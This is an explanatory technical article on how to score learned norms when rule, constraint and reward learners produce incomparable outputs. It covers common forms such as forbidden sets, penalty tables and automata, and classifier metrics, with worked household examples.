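# How to score learned norms when the learners output rules, constraints or reward functions

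## What the three kinds of norm learner produce, and why their outputs do not compare directly

A norm is a standard that makes behaviour permitted, forbidden or obligatory. A speed limit is a norm, and so is the custom of knocking before entering a bedroom. People learn many norms without hearing them stated, by watching what others do and avoid. Norm learning is the attempt to get a computer program to do the same. The program receives recordings of behaviour and returns a description of the norms behind it. The research draws on machine learning, robotics and the study of multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots ("agents") act in one environment.

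Programs usually have to learn norms because nobody has written them down in a form the program could read. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes an agent that joins an existing society and risks breaking its norms unwittingly. For instance, a driver may know the roads between two towns but not know that the police strictly enforce the speed limit on one of them. *NormGym* (2026), a testbed, places a newcomer with its own task in a community subject to a hidden norm. The newcomer's evidence is how the others behave and the public sanctions that follow violations. Of the testbed's 50 norms, 12 concern which locations an agent may enter. The rest govern how or when to act, how to behave relative to other agents, and who gets a shared resource.

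Rule learners return explicit statements, constraint learners return costs or forbidden regions, and reward learners return a numerical reward function. These different forms make scoring harder than simply checking each output against the true norm, which the tester knows from having built it into the test world. The outputs are hard to compare because of how the field describes behaviour.

### States, actions and policies

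Most of this work models the world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. For a robot that carries linen through a house, a state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is and which rooms have people in them. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as entering the next room. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function R gives a number for each step, which is high for steps that serve the agent's goals. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

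A policy is a complete way of acting: what to do, or with what probability, in every state. Its value is the total reward it brings on average, with later rewards counting for less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, s and a are the states and actions at successive steps, and E is the average over all random outcomes. An optimal policy is one with the highest value. A run is the sequence of states and actions an agent goes through, and a demonstration is a recorded run by an agent that the learner assumes at least mostly follows the norms.

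*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) defines a norm as a function that takes an agent's history so far and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. In the paper's simulated world of orchards and rivers, a prohibition names some actions and an effect that those actions must not have. For example, agents must not move onto a square that holds apples and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation names a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, an agent in the cleaner's role who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within the next 20 steps. The function takes a history as input because the river's current state alone does not show whether the cleaner has missed the deadline.

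A second way to bring in norms, the constrained MDP, uses only numbers. It adds to the reward function a cost function c, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and a limit ε. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost is at most ε. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish hard from soft constraints. A constraint is hard if ε equals the lowest cost that any run can have, usually zero, so that no run may exceed it. It is soft if ε is higher, so that some runs may exceed it as long as the average does not. Suppose entering an occupied bedroom has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1. Without discounting, the robot may then walk in on someone once in every ten runs and still satisfy the constraint.

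### Rule learners

A rule learner takes demonstrations and returns statements in a formal language. The language is often linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time ("always", "eventually", "next", "until") to "and", "or" and "not". For example, a learned formula might be "always (not in an occupied bedroom)". Such a formula is either true or false of a whole run, as Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) explain in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*.

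How does a program search a language? Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, treat a rule as the set of runs that satisfy it, and work through a pool of candidate rules. For each candidate the program needs two proportions: p, the share of the time that the demonstrators satisfy the rule, and q, the share of the time that an agent acting at random would satisfy it. The program discards any rule for which p is lower than q. Among the rest it prefers the one with the largest information gain,

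D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the demonstrators always follow a rule that random movement satisfies half the time, D is ln 2, or about 0.69. If random movement satisfies the rule 99 times in 100, D is only about 0.01, so the rule explains almost none of the demonstrators' behavior even though they never broke it.

Applying some norms requires memory of earlier events. In one example, a robot must reach a charging tile without touching lava, and if it has stepped in water, it must cross a drying tile before it charges. Whether it may step onto the charger therefore depends on where it has been. A reward based only on the present state cannot express this unless someone adds the relevant history to the state, which tends to make the number of states explode.

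The rules a learner can find depend heavily on the vocabulary its designer supplies. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) searches an enormous class of possible rules, but these are built from a small number of basic predicates fixed in advance, and the paper lists larger vocabularies as future work. A learner that has a predicate for red doors but none for occupancy will write rules about doors, even if the actual norm is about occupancy.

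Even within this family the outputs vary. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) learns a minimal formula from records that may contain errors. It groups each recorded run with the runs that differ from it in a few places, and requires the formula to fit at least one run in each group. Oren and Meneguzzi's program returns a list of obligations and a list of potential prohibitions. It starts from all conceivable obligations and removes those that some observed run did not fulfil. For prohibitions, it works out the other plans that would have reached the same goal and lists what those plans involve that the observed agents always avoided. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris never pass through London, though the flights connect there, "do not go via London" is listed as a potential prohibition. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's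 agents assign a probability to every candidate norm, then either comply with those above a threshold or draw a set at random to comply with for a while. A tester may therefore receive a formula, lists of possible norms or a set of probabilities, all described as learned rules. The evidence also varies. Most methods learn only from good behaviour, though the review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) also allows for examples of bad behaviour.

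### Constraint learners

A constraint learner usually starts with more information, because it takes the demonstrators' reward as known. It then infers what they were avoiding while they pursued that reward. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) is a good example. Its program receives an MDP with its reward function, plus a set of demonstrations, and returns a set of forbidden state-action pairs. These can rule out a particular action in a particular state, a state altogether, or anything with a given feature.

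The inference assumes that demonstrators are roughly but not perfectly rational, so that the probability of a run grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a demonstrator can go through one room for a reward of 10, through another for 8, or around both for 4, and chooses the 8. With no constraint, the model gives that choice a probability of about 12%, because the route with a reward of 10 takes nearly all the rest. If the first room is forbidden, the probability rises to about 98%. The program looks for the constraint that removes as much probability as possible from the runs nobody took, without ruling out any demonstrated run. As Scobee and Sastry point out, every demonstration must respect a constraint perfectly for the program to learn it, so one careless demonstrator can prevent it from learning a real norm.

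Later methods drop the explicit set and train a neural network. In the common pattern described by Liu and colleagues, the learner finds the best policy under the current constraints, compares it with the demonstrations, and marks as suspect the places where the policy goes but the demonstrators do not. It repeats these steps until the policy and the demonstrations agree. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) follows this pattern, using a classifier trained to distinguish states visited by the learned policy from those visited by the expert. The network outputs a score for each state or action, which a designer reads as a cost.

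Taking the reward as known reduces ambiguity, because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour. A demonstrator who avoids a room may be obeying a rule or may dislike the room, and fixing the reward rules out the second explanation by assumption. Several forbidden regions can still explain the same detour equally well, so many methods prefer the smallest region that explains it.

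### Reward learners

A reward learner makes no such separation. Its method, inverse reinforcement learning, takes the MDP without its reward function, together with the demonstrations, and returns a reward function under which the demonstrations look close to optimal. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common form in which the reward is a weighted sum of features,

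R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … ,

where a feature φ might be "distance to the goal" or "inside a bedroom" and the program's job is to find the weights w. Everything the demonstrator did has to come out of these weights. Any norm that was at work is somewhere in the table as a low number, mixed up with tastes, costs of effort and the pull of the goal.

A reward learner can take exactly the same input as a rule learner. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) starts from the same sets of recorded runs as inverse reinforcement learning but computes a formula instead, partly in answer to critics who argued that human instructors find reward functions hard to understand and correct. However, a reward function represents the demonstrator's goal, so a robot can use it to plan in situations where no demonstration applies. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*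 (2026), a textbook, presents this as the advantage of reward learning over copying actions. The same textbook calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any demonstration. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that many reward functions can fit equally well even in the limit of infinite data.

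### Why there is no common unit

A formula contains no quantities, so it is equally false of a run that breaks the norm once and one that breaks it five times.

The numbers in a cost table are meaningful only relative to the limit. Doubling every cost and the limit leaves the same policies acceptable. Under a hard limit of zero, even the relative sizes of the costs don't matter, because a cost of 0.01 forbids an action just as a cost of 100 does. Methods also compute costs differently. If a network gives an action a probability φ of being safe, some methods in Liu and colleagues' survey set the cost to 1 − φ and others set it to −log φ. An action with a 1% chance of being safe then has a cost of 0.99 under the first convention and about 4.6 under the second, even though both learners give it the same probability.

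Reward tables are also hard to compare directly. Arora and Doshi reject the obvious measure, the distance between the learned table and the true one. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can make the distance arbitrarily large. Two tables that agree almost everywhere can also produce very different behaviour if they differ at a few crucial steps.

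An example from Liu and colleagues suggests that a prohibition cannot be converted into a penalty of a specific size. The shortest path to a goal passes through a certain state and earns 10. The next shortest avoids that state and earns 9, and the experts always take it. A constraint learner can explain this by forbidding the state, and a reward learner can explain it by subtracting any amount greater than 1 from the value of going there. The demonstrations therefore fit the ban and penalties of 1.01, 5 and 1,000 equally well, but the choice among them matters once the payoffs change.

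In constrained MDPs, the Lagrange multiplier λ looks like an exchange rate because it merges reward and cost into the single quantity r − λc. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, calls such multipliers "conversion factors" and gives a small example where they fail. An agent starts either on the left or on the right, and only one step counts. Moving from left to right earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward, which must average at least zero. Staying on the left earns nothing on either, and starting on the right earns +1 on both. If the agent starts on the left three times in four, the best policy within the limit moves in a third of those cases. The correct multiplier here is 1, which makes moving worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying. The merged reward therefore scores the best compliant policy the same as one that always moves and breaks the limit.

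The outputs differ in what they can express as well as in their units. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective and asked of each pair whether one could reproduce, in every environment, every ranking of policies that the other could produce. For many pairs, neither could. Linear temporal logic and several extensions of ordinary reward functions can each express some task that the others cannot, so one learner's output may have no equivalent in another's terms. Putting the outputs into a common form therefore requires some choices, which are described after an example small enough to check by hand.

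### Ten rooms, four trips, three learners

An invented house has ten rooms. The true norm is "do not enter occupied bedrooms", and the occupied bedrooms are rooms 1, 2 and 3. Rooms 1, 2, 4 and 5 happen to have red doors. Three learners have watched demonstrators do their usual activities in the house. The demonstrators had no reason to enter room 3, even apart from the norm.

The rule learner outputs "do not enter rooms with red doors", which covers rooms 1, 2, 4 and 5. The constraint learner forbids only room 1. The reward learner outputs a reward function that subtracts 1.5 for entering room 1, 0.5 for room 2 and 2 for room 3.

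Each learner then makes four test trips. On trip 1, it can go through room 1 for a reward of 10 or room 7 for 8. On trip 2, it can go through room 2 for 10 or room 4 for 9. On trip 3, it can go through room 5 for 10, and on trip 4, room 8 for 10. Every trip also has a detour that avoids all the rooms, for a reward of 4. Each learner takes the route with the highest reward among those its norm allows. For the reward learner, this is the route with the highest reward after the subtractions.

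All three learners are given the payoffs. This is standard for a constraint learner, but it makes the reward learner's task easier than usual. A reward learner would ordinarily have to infer the payoffs along with everything else, and its 1.5 would then have no fixed scale. Here, 1.5 is in the same units as the trip payoffs.

| | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Trip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes on offer (besides the detour, 4) | room 1 (10), room 7 (8) | room 2 (10), room 4 (9) | room 5 (10) | room 8 (10) |
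| Best route under the true norm | room 7 | room 4 | room 5 | room 8 |
| Rule learner | room 7 | detour | detour | room 8 |
| Constraint learner | room 7 | room 2 | room 5 | room 8 |
| Reward learner | room 1 | room 2 | room 5 | room 8 |

The rule learner takes the detour on trip 2 because both rooms on offer have red doors, and again on trip 3 because room 5 has one. The constraint learner enters room 2 with no indication that anything is wrong with the room. The reward learner assigns lower values to rooms 1 and 2, but not low enough to avoid them. On trip 1 it compares 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 with the reward of 8 for room 7 and goes through the occupied bedroom. On trip 2 it compares 9.5 with 9 and does so again. If the reward for room 7 had been 9 on trip 1, the same subtraction of 1.5 would have kept the learner out of room 1.

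Its largest subtraction is for room 3, an occupied bedroom that neither of the other learners forbids. No trip goes there, so the routes in the table would be the same if that subtraction were zero.

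## Putting rules, costs and rewards into a common form

To compare the rule learner's output about red doors with the amounts the reward learner subtracts, a tester has to convert at least one of them. Rules, constraints and reward functions can all be converted into any of four common forms, but each form loses some information.

A forbidden set lists the state-action pairs, or the histories, that the norm rules out. In the ten-room house, the rule learner's output becomes "entering room 1, 2, 4 or 5", and the constraint learner's output already has this form. A forbidden set cannot show that one violation is worse than another. The reward learner subtracts 0.5 for room 2 and 2 for room 3, but a set can only include or omit each room, depending on the tester's threshold. A set also cannot express a limit on an average, because a soft constraint that allows an average of one intrusion in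 ten runs does not forbid any particular intrusion.

A penalty table gives a number to subtract for each state-action pair. It preserves how severe each violation is, but a tester who converts a ban into a penalty has to invent the number.

A ranking of trajectories, or complete runs, orders them from best to worst. It avoids the problem of units but loses the size of the differences. If one policy produces the best run nine times in ten and the worst run otherwise, and another always produces one from the middle of the ranking, the ranking doesn't determine which policy is better.

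The last form is the policy a planner produces when it pursues the task under each learned norm, such as the routes in the ten-room house. Every output leads to some policy, so this form is always available. However, a policy depends on the payoffs and the quality of the planner as well as the norm, and it gives no information about the norm in places the planner had no reason to go. The reward learner's subtraction for room 3 does not appear in its policy.

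### From a rule to a world with memory

Norms that require memory, like the one about the drying tile, do not fit into the first two forms unless the tester changes the description of the world. One example is the norm "return the key before leaving the building". Suppose the recordings track only a robot's position (lobby, office or street). The key hangs in the lobby, which has the only exit, and a run ends when the robot reaches the street. A forbidden set over positions can either forbid leaving from the lobby, which keeps the robot inside permanently, or allow it, which lets the robot leave with the key.

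The first step is to write the norm in temporal logic as "always, if the robot takes the key, it does not leave until it has returned the key". The standard "until" requires the robot to return the key at some point, while a weaker version lets it keep the key forever as long as it stays inside. The English sentence seems closer to the weaker version, so the example uses that.

Next, the tester turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of memory states as events occur. This requires a labelling function, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines as mapping each step (the state, the action and the next state) to the set of events that are true of it. The events here are taking the key, returning it and leaving. Three memory states are enough. In "clear", the robot has no key to return. In "owing", it has taken the key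 and not returned it. In "broken", it has left with the key.

| Memory state | Takes the key | Returns the key | Leaves | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (start) | owing | clear | clear | clear |
| Owing | owing | clear | broken | owing |
| Broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

Finally, the tester pairs positions with memory states. Only six of the nine pairs can occur: lobby-clear, office-clear, street-clear, lobby-owing, office-owing and street-broken. From lobby-clear, the robot can take the key and move to lobby-owing, walk to office-clear, or leave to street-clear. From lobby-owing, it can return the key and move to lobby-clear, walk to office-owing, or leave to street-broken. From either office state, it can only walk back to the lobby, and its memory state stays the same. The norm now forbids a single state-action pair, leaving from lobby-owing. A constraint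 learner that worked in this world could output exactly that state-action pair, and a penalty table could assign it a penalty.

The enlarged world is called a product. Cho, Jang and Park (2025) use one in *ILCL* to train robots under learned temporal rules. Toro Icarte and colleagues' reward machines are the same sort of automata with rewards attached, so each memory state has its own reward function. In their main example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. This reward depends on more than the robot's position, but Toro Icarte and colleagues show that it is an ordinary Markov reward on pairs of position and memory state, and that every policy earns the same expected reward under either description. Using the product multiplies the number of states by at most the number of memory states.

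Two kinds of norm still do not fit. The first requires counting without limit, which an automaton cannot do because its memory is finite. An automaton can represent "Return as many keys as you took" for a board with five keys, but not for an unlimited supply.

Obligations without a deadline are the other kind. If the norm is "return the key eventually", a robot that keeps the key forever never takes a forbidden step, so no forbidden set captures its failure. A reward doesn't capture it exactly either. Suppose a policy returns the key with a fixed probability at each step. Over an unlimited run, it will return the key eventually if that probability is above zero, even if it is one in a million, and never if it is zero. The temporal logic formula therefore gives full marks in the first case and none in the second. A discounted reward for returning the key shrinks gradually towards zero as the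 probability falls, with no jump. Subramani and colleagues prove that, in general, reward machines and Markov rewards can only evaluate policies continuously, while temporal logic can produce jumps. A tester can get round this by adding a deadline, or by penalising any run that ends with the robot in an "owing" state.

The tester's choice of when to add the memory also matters. If the states that a constraint learner or reward learner sees in training already include "owing" and "clear", the tester has given it much of the norm. If they don't, the learner may be unable to express the norm. Cho and colleagues tested their rule learner against three methods that attach costs to single state-action pairs. In new environments, all three had violation rates above 85.9%. One of the true norms was "always avoid red, and avoid blue until you reach green", but the states did not record whether the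 robot had already reached green. It is hard to tell how much of the gap between these methods and the rule learner reflects worse learning and how much reflects an output format that could not express the norm.

### From a prohibition to a penalty

Many planners accept only rewards, so a tester may replace a ban with a large penalty. In the ten-room house, for example, the rule learner's ban on red doors could become a penalty of 5 for entering rooms 1, 2, 4 or 5.

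| | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Trip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values after the penalty | room 7: 8; room 1: 5; detour: 4 | room 2: 5; room 4: 4; detour: 4 | room 5: 5; detour: 4 | room 8: 10; detour: 4 |
| Route under the ban | room 7 | detour | detour | room 8 |
| Route under the penalty | room 7 | room 2 | room 5 | room 8 |

Room 2 is an occupied bedroom, so the rule learner now breaks the true norm on trip 2. The conversion caused this violation, since the learner's output did not change. On trip 3 the conversion happens to help, because nobody occupies room 5 and the detour was unnecessary. The same conversion does not change the constraint learner's behavior, because its only ban is on room 1 and a penalty of 5 is enough to enforce it when room 7's reward is only 2 lower.

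To act as a prohibition on these trips, the penalty must exceed 6, the largest gap between a forbidden route and the best permitted one (10 for a red-door room against 4 for the detour). This threshold depends on the trips available, so it can change while the norm stays the same. If a new trip offered 20 for going through room 2, the penalty would have to exceed 16. The threshold also rises when a route only sometimes leads into a forbidden room. Suppose a corridor is worth 10 and leads the robot into room 2 one time in ten, and the alternative is the detour, worth 4. The expected penalty for taking the corridor is only a tenth of the full penalty, so the full penalty must exceed 60 to deter the robot.

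A penalty that produces the right best route can still rank the other policies wrongly. Suppose the penalty for room 2 is 7 on trip 2 under the true norm. One policy goes through room 4 for a reward of 9 but enters room 2 once in a thousand trips, and another always takes the detour for a reward of 4. A tester who puts compliance first prefers the detour, but the penalty table gives the first policy an average of 8.994 and the second 4. The penalty would have to exceed 5,001 to reverse this order, or about 5 million if the lapse occurred once in a million trips. No single penalty is high enough for every lapse rate.

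Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove this in general. They show that when an objective combines several reward functions, a single Markov reward function can rank all policies in the same order only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of those functions. "Comply first, then maximise reward" and "maximise reward among the policies that stay within the limit" aren't weighted sums, so no single Markov reward function can reproduce their rankings, except in degenerate cases such as when every policy already complies.

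The result depends on requiring the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate also note that, for any single deterministic policy, some Markov reward makes it optimal. So a penalty table is enough for a tester with a perfect planner and a fixed set of trips. They require the full ranking because training rarely finds the optimal policy, so it matters how the reward orders the imperfect ones. Scoring needs the full ranking for the same reason, since the policies a tester scores are usually imperfect too.

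In Cho and colleagues' robot tasks, such a conversion can penalize steps that the norm allows. In one task, a gripper inserts a peg into a tilted hole and must keep the peg in contact with the hole for part of the movement. The learned rule can be checked only on a complete run. Liu and colleagues' survey calls this a trajectory-based constraint and notes that it can be more expressive than a sum of costs over steps. The training algorithm, however, needs a cost at every step, so Cho and colleagues give each step the average cost of the stored runs that contain it. If half of the stored runs in which a robot takes a key end in a violation, then taking the key gets a cost of about a half, although the norm allows it. The algorithm then multiplies these costs by a Lagrange multiplier and subtracts them from the reward.

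With holes at steeper angles than in training, 63.3% of the resulting runs violated the true norm. Cho and colleagues say this is because a breach at a single time step marks the whole run as a violation, and because the Lagrangian approximation softened the rule in favour of high reward. They also examined one learned rule for this task using only runs that fully complied with it, and 11.2% of those runs violated the true norm. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers five learned rules and the second covers one. Still, the difference suggests that much of the 63.3% came from the conversion and training rather than from errors in the rules.

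### Norms that limit averages

A high enough penalty can replace a strict ban on a known set of trips. For norms that limit how often something happens, even a high penalty can fail. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove two propositions about this, both using an example with one state and two actions.

Suppose a robot must take one of two lifts, A or B, on every trip, and the norm is that it may use neither lift for more than half of its trips. The only policy that complies is to choose at random with equal probability. A reward learner that watches a compliant robot has to find rewards under which this policy is optimal. It must give both lifts the same reward, because otherwise always taking the lift with the higher reward would be better. But then always taking lift A is also optimal, and that policy breaks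 the norm.

For some constrained problems, every reward function that inverse reinforcement learning could return also has optimal policies that violate the constraints (Proposition 1). This follows because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained MDP may have only randomised optimal policies.

Proposition 2 concerns several demonstrators who share a norm but have different goals. There may be no single penalty table that, added to each demonstrator's own reward, explains everyone's behaviour. Suppose the first robot earns 1 in either lift, and the second earns 0 in lift A and 1 in lift B. Both comply with the norm, so both choose a lift at random. Random choice is optimal for the first robot only if the two lifts carry equal penalties, and for the second only if lift B's penalty is larger by exactly 1. No table satisfies both conditions, even though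 the learner here knows both reward functions exactly.

Penalty tables can still represent strict bans such as "do not enter occupied bedrooms", because with a finite list of trips a tester can always set the penalty high enough. The propositions don't affect this case, since their proofs rely on limits of one half, which make randomness necessary. They rule out penalty tables as a general common form, because a test suite that includes quotas or tolerances will contain norms that no table reproduces.

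Lindner and colleagues' own method avoids penalties. It treats the norm as a set of acceptable policies, and counts a policy as safe if its average behaviour is a weighted average of the demonstrators' behaviour. Suppose the norm only limits lift A to half of all trips, and one demonstrator uses it for 20% of trips and another for 45%. The method then accepts anything from 20% to 45%. These policies are guaranteed to be safe because mixing compliant policies keeps the averages within the limits. But the method also excludes a robot that uses lift A for 10% of its trips, even though the true norm allows this. Lindner and colleagues show that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions, so the method is cautious because the evidence is limited.

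### Norms about combinations and possibilities

Some norms are about how choices fit together. "Leave by a different door from the one you came in by" accepts front then back, or back then front, and rejects the other two combinations. Suppose the state records only whether the robot is on its way in or out. Let x be the extra reward for using the front door instead of the back door on the way in, and y the same on the way out. The four combinations are then worth the following:

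- front then back: x
- back then front: y
- front both times: x + y
- back both times: 0

For the first two combinations to be the best, x must equal y, x must be at least 0, and x must be at least x + y, so y cannot be positive. Both are therefore 0, and all four combinations tie. This is a household version of an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which proves that no Markov reward function can reproduce certain sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies and rankings of trajectories. Another of its examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid.

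Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny worlds, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings a reward function existed for only some of the sets. The share fell as the policies within a set became less alike. People do not choose norms at random, so these results are weak evidence of how many real norms are affected. More usefully for a tester, they also give an efficient algorithm that, for any finite, fully known environment, either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without any one function working in all of them, so a tester has to check a penalty table again for each new building.

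Adding memory to the state solves the door problem. If the state on the way out includes the door the robot entered by, the norm becomes two forbidden pairs. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes a similar point about Abel and colleagues' theorem, which applies to rewards defined on the environment's own states.

Another option is to keep several tables instead of one. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some collection of reward functions. For the doors, one table can count uses of the front door and another uses of the back door, each with a limit of 1. The two acceptable policies are the only deterministic ones that stay within both limits. But a robot that tosses a coin at each door also stays within them, because it uses each door once on average, even though half of its runs break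 the norm.

Formalisms that rank trajectories also have gaps in what they can express. A temporal-logic formula divides runs into two groups, so it cannot put three fixed routes into a strict order, as the reward learner's table can. No way of scoring individual runs can express a soft constraint such as "make this happen at least half the time, and beyond that it doesn't matter". Subramani and colleagues show that any score high enough to encourage a run also encourages making that run as frequent as possible. Their proofs cover only policies that act on the present state, and the paper leaves open which of the more expressive formalisms are usable in practice.

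Norms about what an agent could have done are the hardest to convert. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot that never goes back can still comply, as long as the way back stays open. The same run can therefore comply in a building with two exits but break the norm in a building with one. A list or ranking of runs cannot express the norm unless it also describes the building, and Skalse and Abate prove that ordinary reward functions typically cannot express such tasks either.

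### Choosing a form

When choosing a common form, the tester should start from the true norm, which they know, rather than from the output of whichever learner is easiest to work with.

1. Check whether earlier events affect what the norm allows. If they do, build the automaton and score in the product world. A learned rule may need an automaton of its own, in which case each state records the position, the memory for the true norm and the memory for the learned one. If a learner trained without memory, copy its verdict on leaving the lobby to both lobby-clear and lobby-owing.
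2. If the norm bans particular steps, use a forbidden set. If it limits an average, keep the costs with their limits and compare policies. If it grades whole runs, use a ranking.
3. If the planner accepts only rewards, work out the penalty from the test trips: take the largest payoff gap and divide it by the smallest chance of a violation on a tempting route. Then compare the routes before and after the conversion. Report any trip on which they differ as a conversion error, separately from the learner's own errors.
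4. Apply the same conversion to every learner and fix it before looking at any scores. Whether a prohibition should have a price at all is a separate question.

It is worth scoring learned norms in at least two forms, preferably forms that lose different information. A forbidden set and a policy work well together because the set includes rooms that no trip visits, and the policy shows whether the learned costs or rewards are large enough to change behaviour. In the ten-room house, if every subtraction from the reward counts as a ban, the reward learner's forbidden set is rooms 1, 2 and 3, which matches the true norm exactly, while the constraint learner's set misses two of the three. But the constraint learner has the better policy, because it enters an occupied bedroom on only one of the four trips and the reward learner does so on two.

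## Scoring a learned norm as a classifier of permitted and forbidden actions

Once each output is expressed as a forbidden set, a tester can score it like a spam filter, by checking its classifications against known answers. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a sample of situation-action pairs from the test world. Each situation has to record everything the true norm depends on, including any relevant history.
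2. Label each pair as permitted or forbidden under the true norm.
3. Look up each learned norm's verdict on the same pairs.
4. Count the four possible outcomes.

With "forbidden" as the positive class, a true positive (TP) is a forbidden pair that the learned norm also forbids, and a true negative (TN) is a permitted pair that it also permits. A false positive (FP) is a permitted pair that the learned norm forbids, which is over-restriction. A false negative (FN) is a forbidden pair that it permits. The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

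- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the learned prohibitions that are correct
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the true prohibitions that the learner found
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- balanced accuracy = the average of TP / (TP + FN) and TN / (TN + FP), so that forbidden and permitted pairs each contribute half

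Precision and recall over whole rules measure something different from precision and recall over actions. The ten-room house has ten pairs, one for entering each room.

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Constraint learner | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
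| Reward learner, any penalty counts | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reward learner, only penalties above 1 count | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Everything allowed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A norm that forbade all ten rooms would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.30. Their ordinary average is 0.65, but the F1 is 0.46.

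The rule learner has the same accuracy as a norm that allows everything, even though the rule learner found two of the three occupied bedrooms. The problem gets worse as forbidden actions become rarer. If the house had 90 more rooms, all unoccupied and without red doors, both would be 97% accurate. The F1 scores would stay at 0 for allowing everything and 0.57 for the rule learner, because the formula doesn't include true negatives. The rule learner's balanced accuracy would rise from 0.69 to 0.82, since it would be right about 95 of the 97 permitted rooms.

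F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. With "permitted" as the positive class, the constraint learner has an F1 of 0.88 and the rule learner 0.77, which reverses their order. Allowing every action scores 0.82, which is higher than the rule learner. Papers use both conventions. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) counts compliant behaviour as positive. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) also treats "permitted" as positive, since its true-positive rates are for the unconstrained region. The baseline method in that paper identified only rectangles around the demonstrated paths as permitted and missed most of the permitted area. This gives it a low true-positive rate there, but with "forbidden" as positive it would be a high false-positive rate.

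"False positive rate" has two meanings. The standard one is the share of permitted pairs that the learner forbids, which is 2 out of 7, or 0.29, for the rule learner. Scobee and Sastry use the term for the share of learned constraints that are wrong (1 minus precision), which is 0.50 for the rule learner. A tester who collects figures from several papers should recompute them from the four counts where possible.

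### A robot that learns who owns what

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) reports both accuracy and F1, along with a baseline that allows everything. The simulated world has 20 coloured blocks. Three agents own five blocks each, and nobody owns the other five. The true norms forbid throwing away any owned block, picking up agent 2's blocks, and collecting red blocks. The learner receives permissions and prohibitions for particular blocks ("you may not throw this one away") and induces general rules from them. In the noisy condition, it knows who owns each block with only 40% to 80% certainty.

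| Accuracy / F1 | All permissions given | Half given | A quarter given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership certain | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.945 / 0.875 | 0.787 / 0.523 |
| Ownership noisy | 0.889 / 0.840 | 0.842 / 0.724 | 0.761 / 0.519 |
| Everything allowed | 0.583 / 0 | 0.583 / 0 | 0.583 / 0 |

The middle column is uncertain, because the paper's results table puts it at 50% and its description of the experiment puts it at 75%.

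The baseline accuracy of 0.583 follows from the set-up. On average, throwing away is forbidden for 75% of the blocks and each of the other two actions for 25%, so 58.3% of the block-action pairs are permitted. When the permissions drop from all to a quarter, accuracy falls by about a fifth but F1 falls by nearly half.

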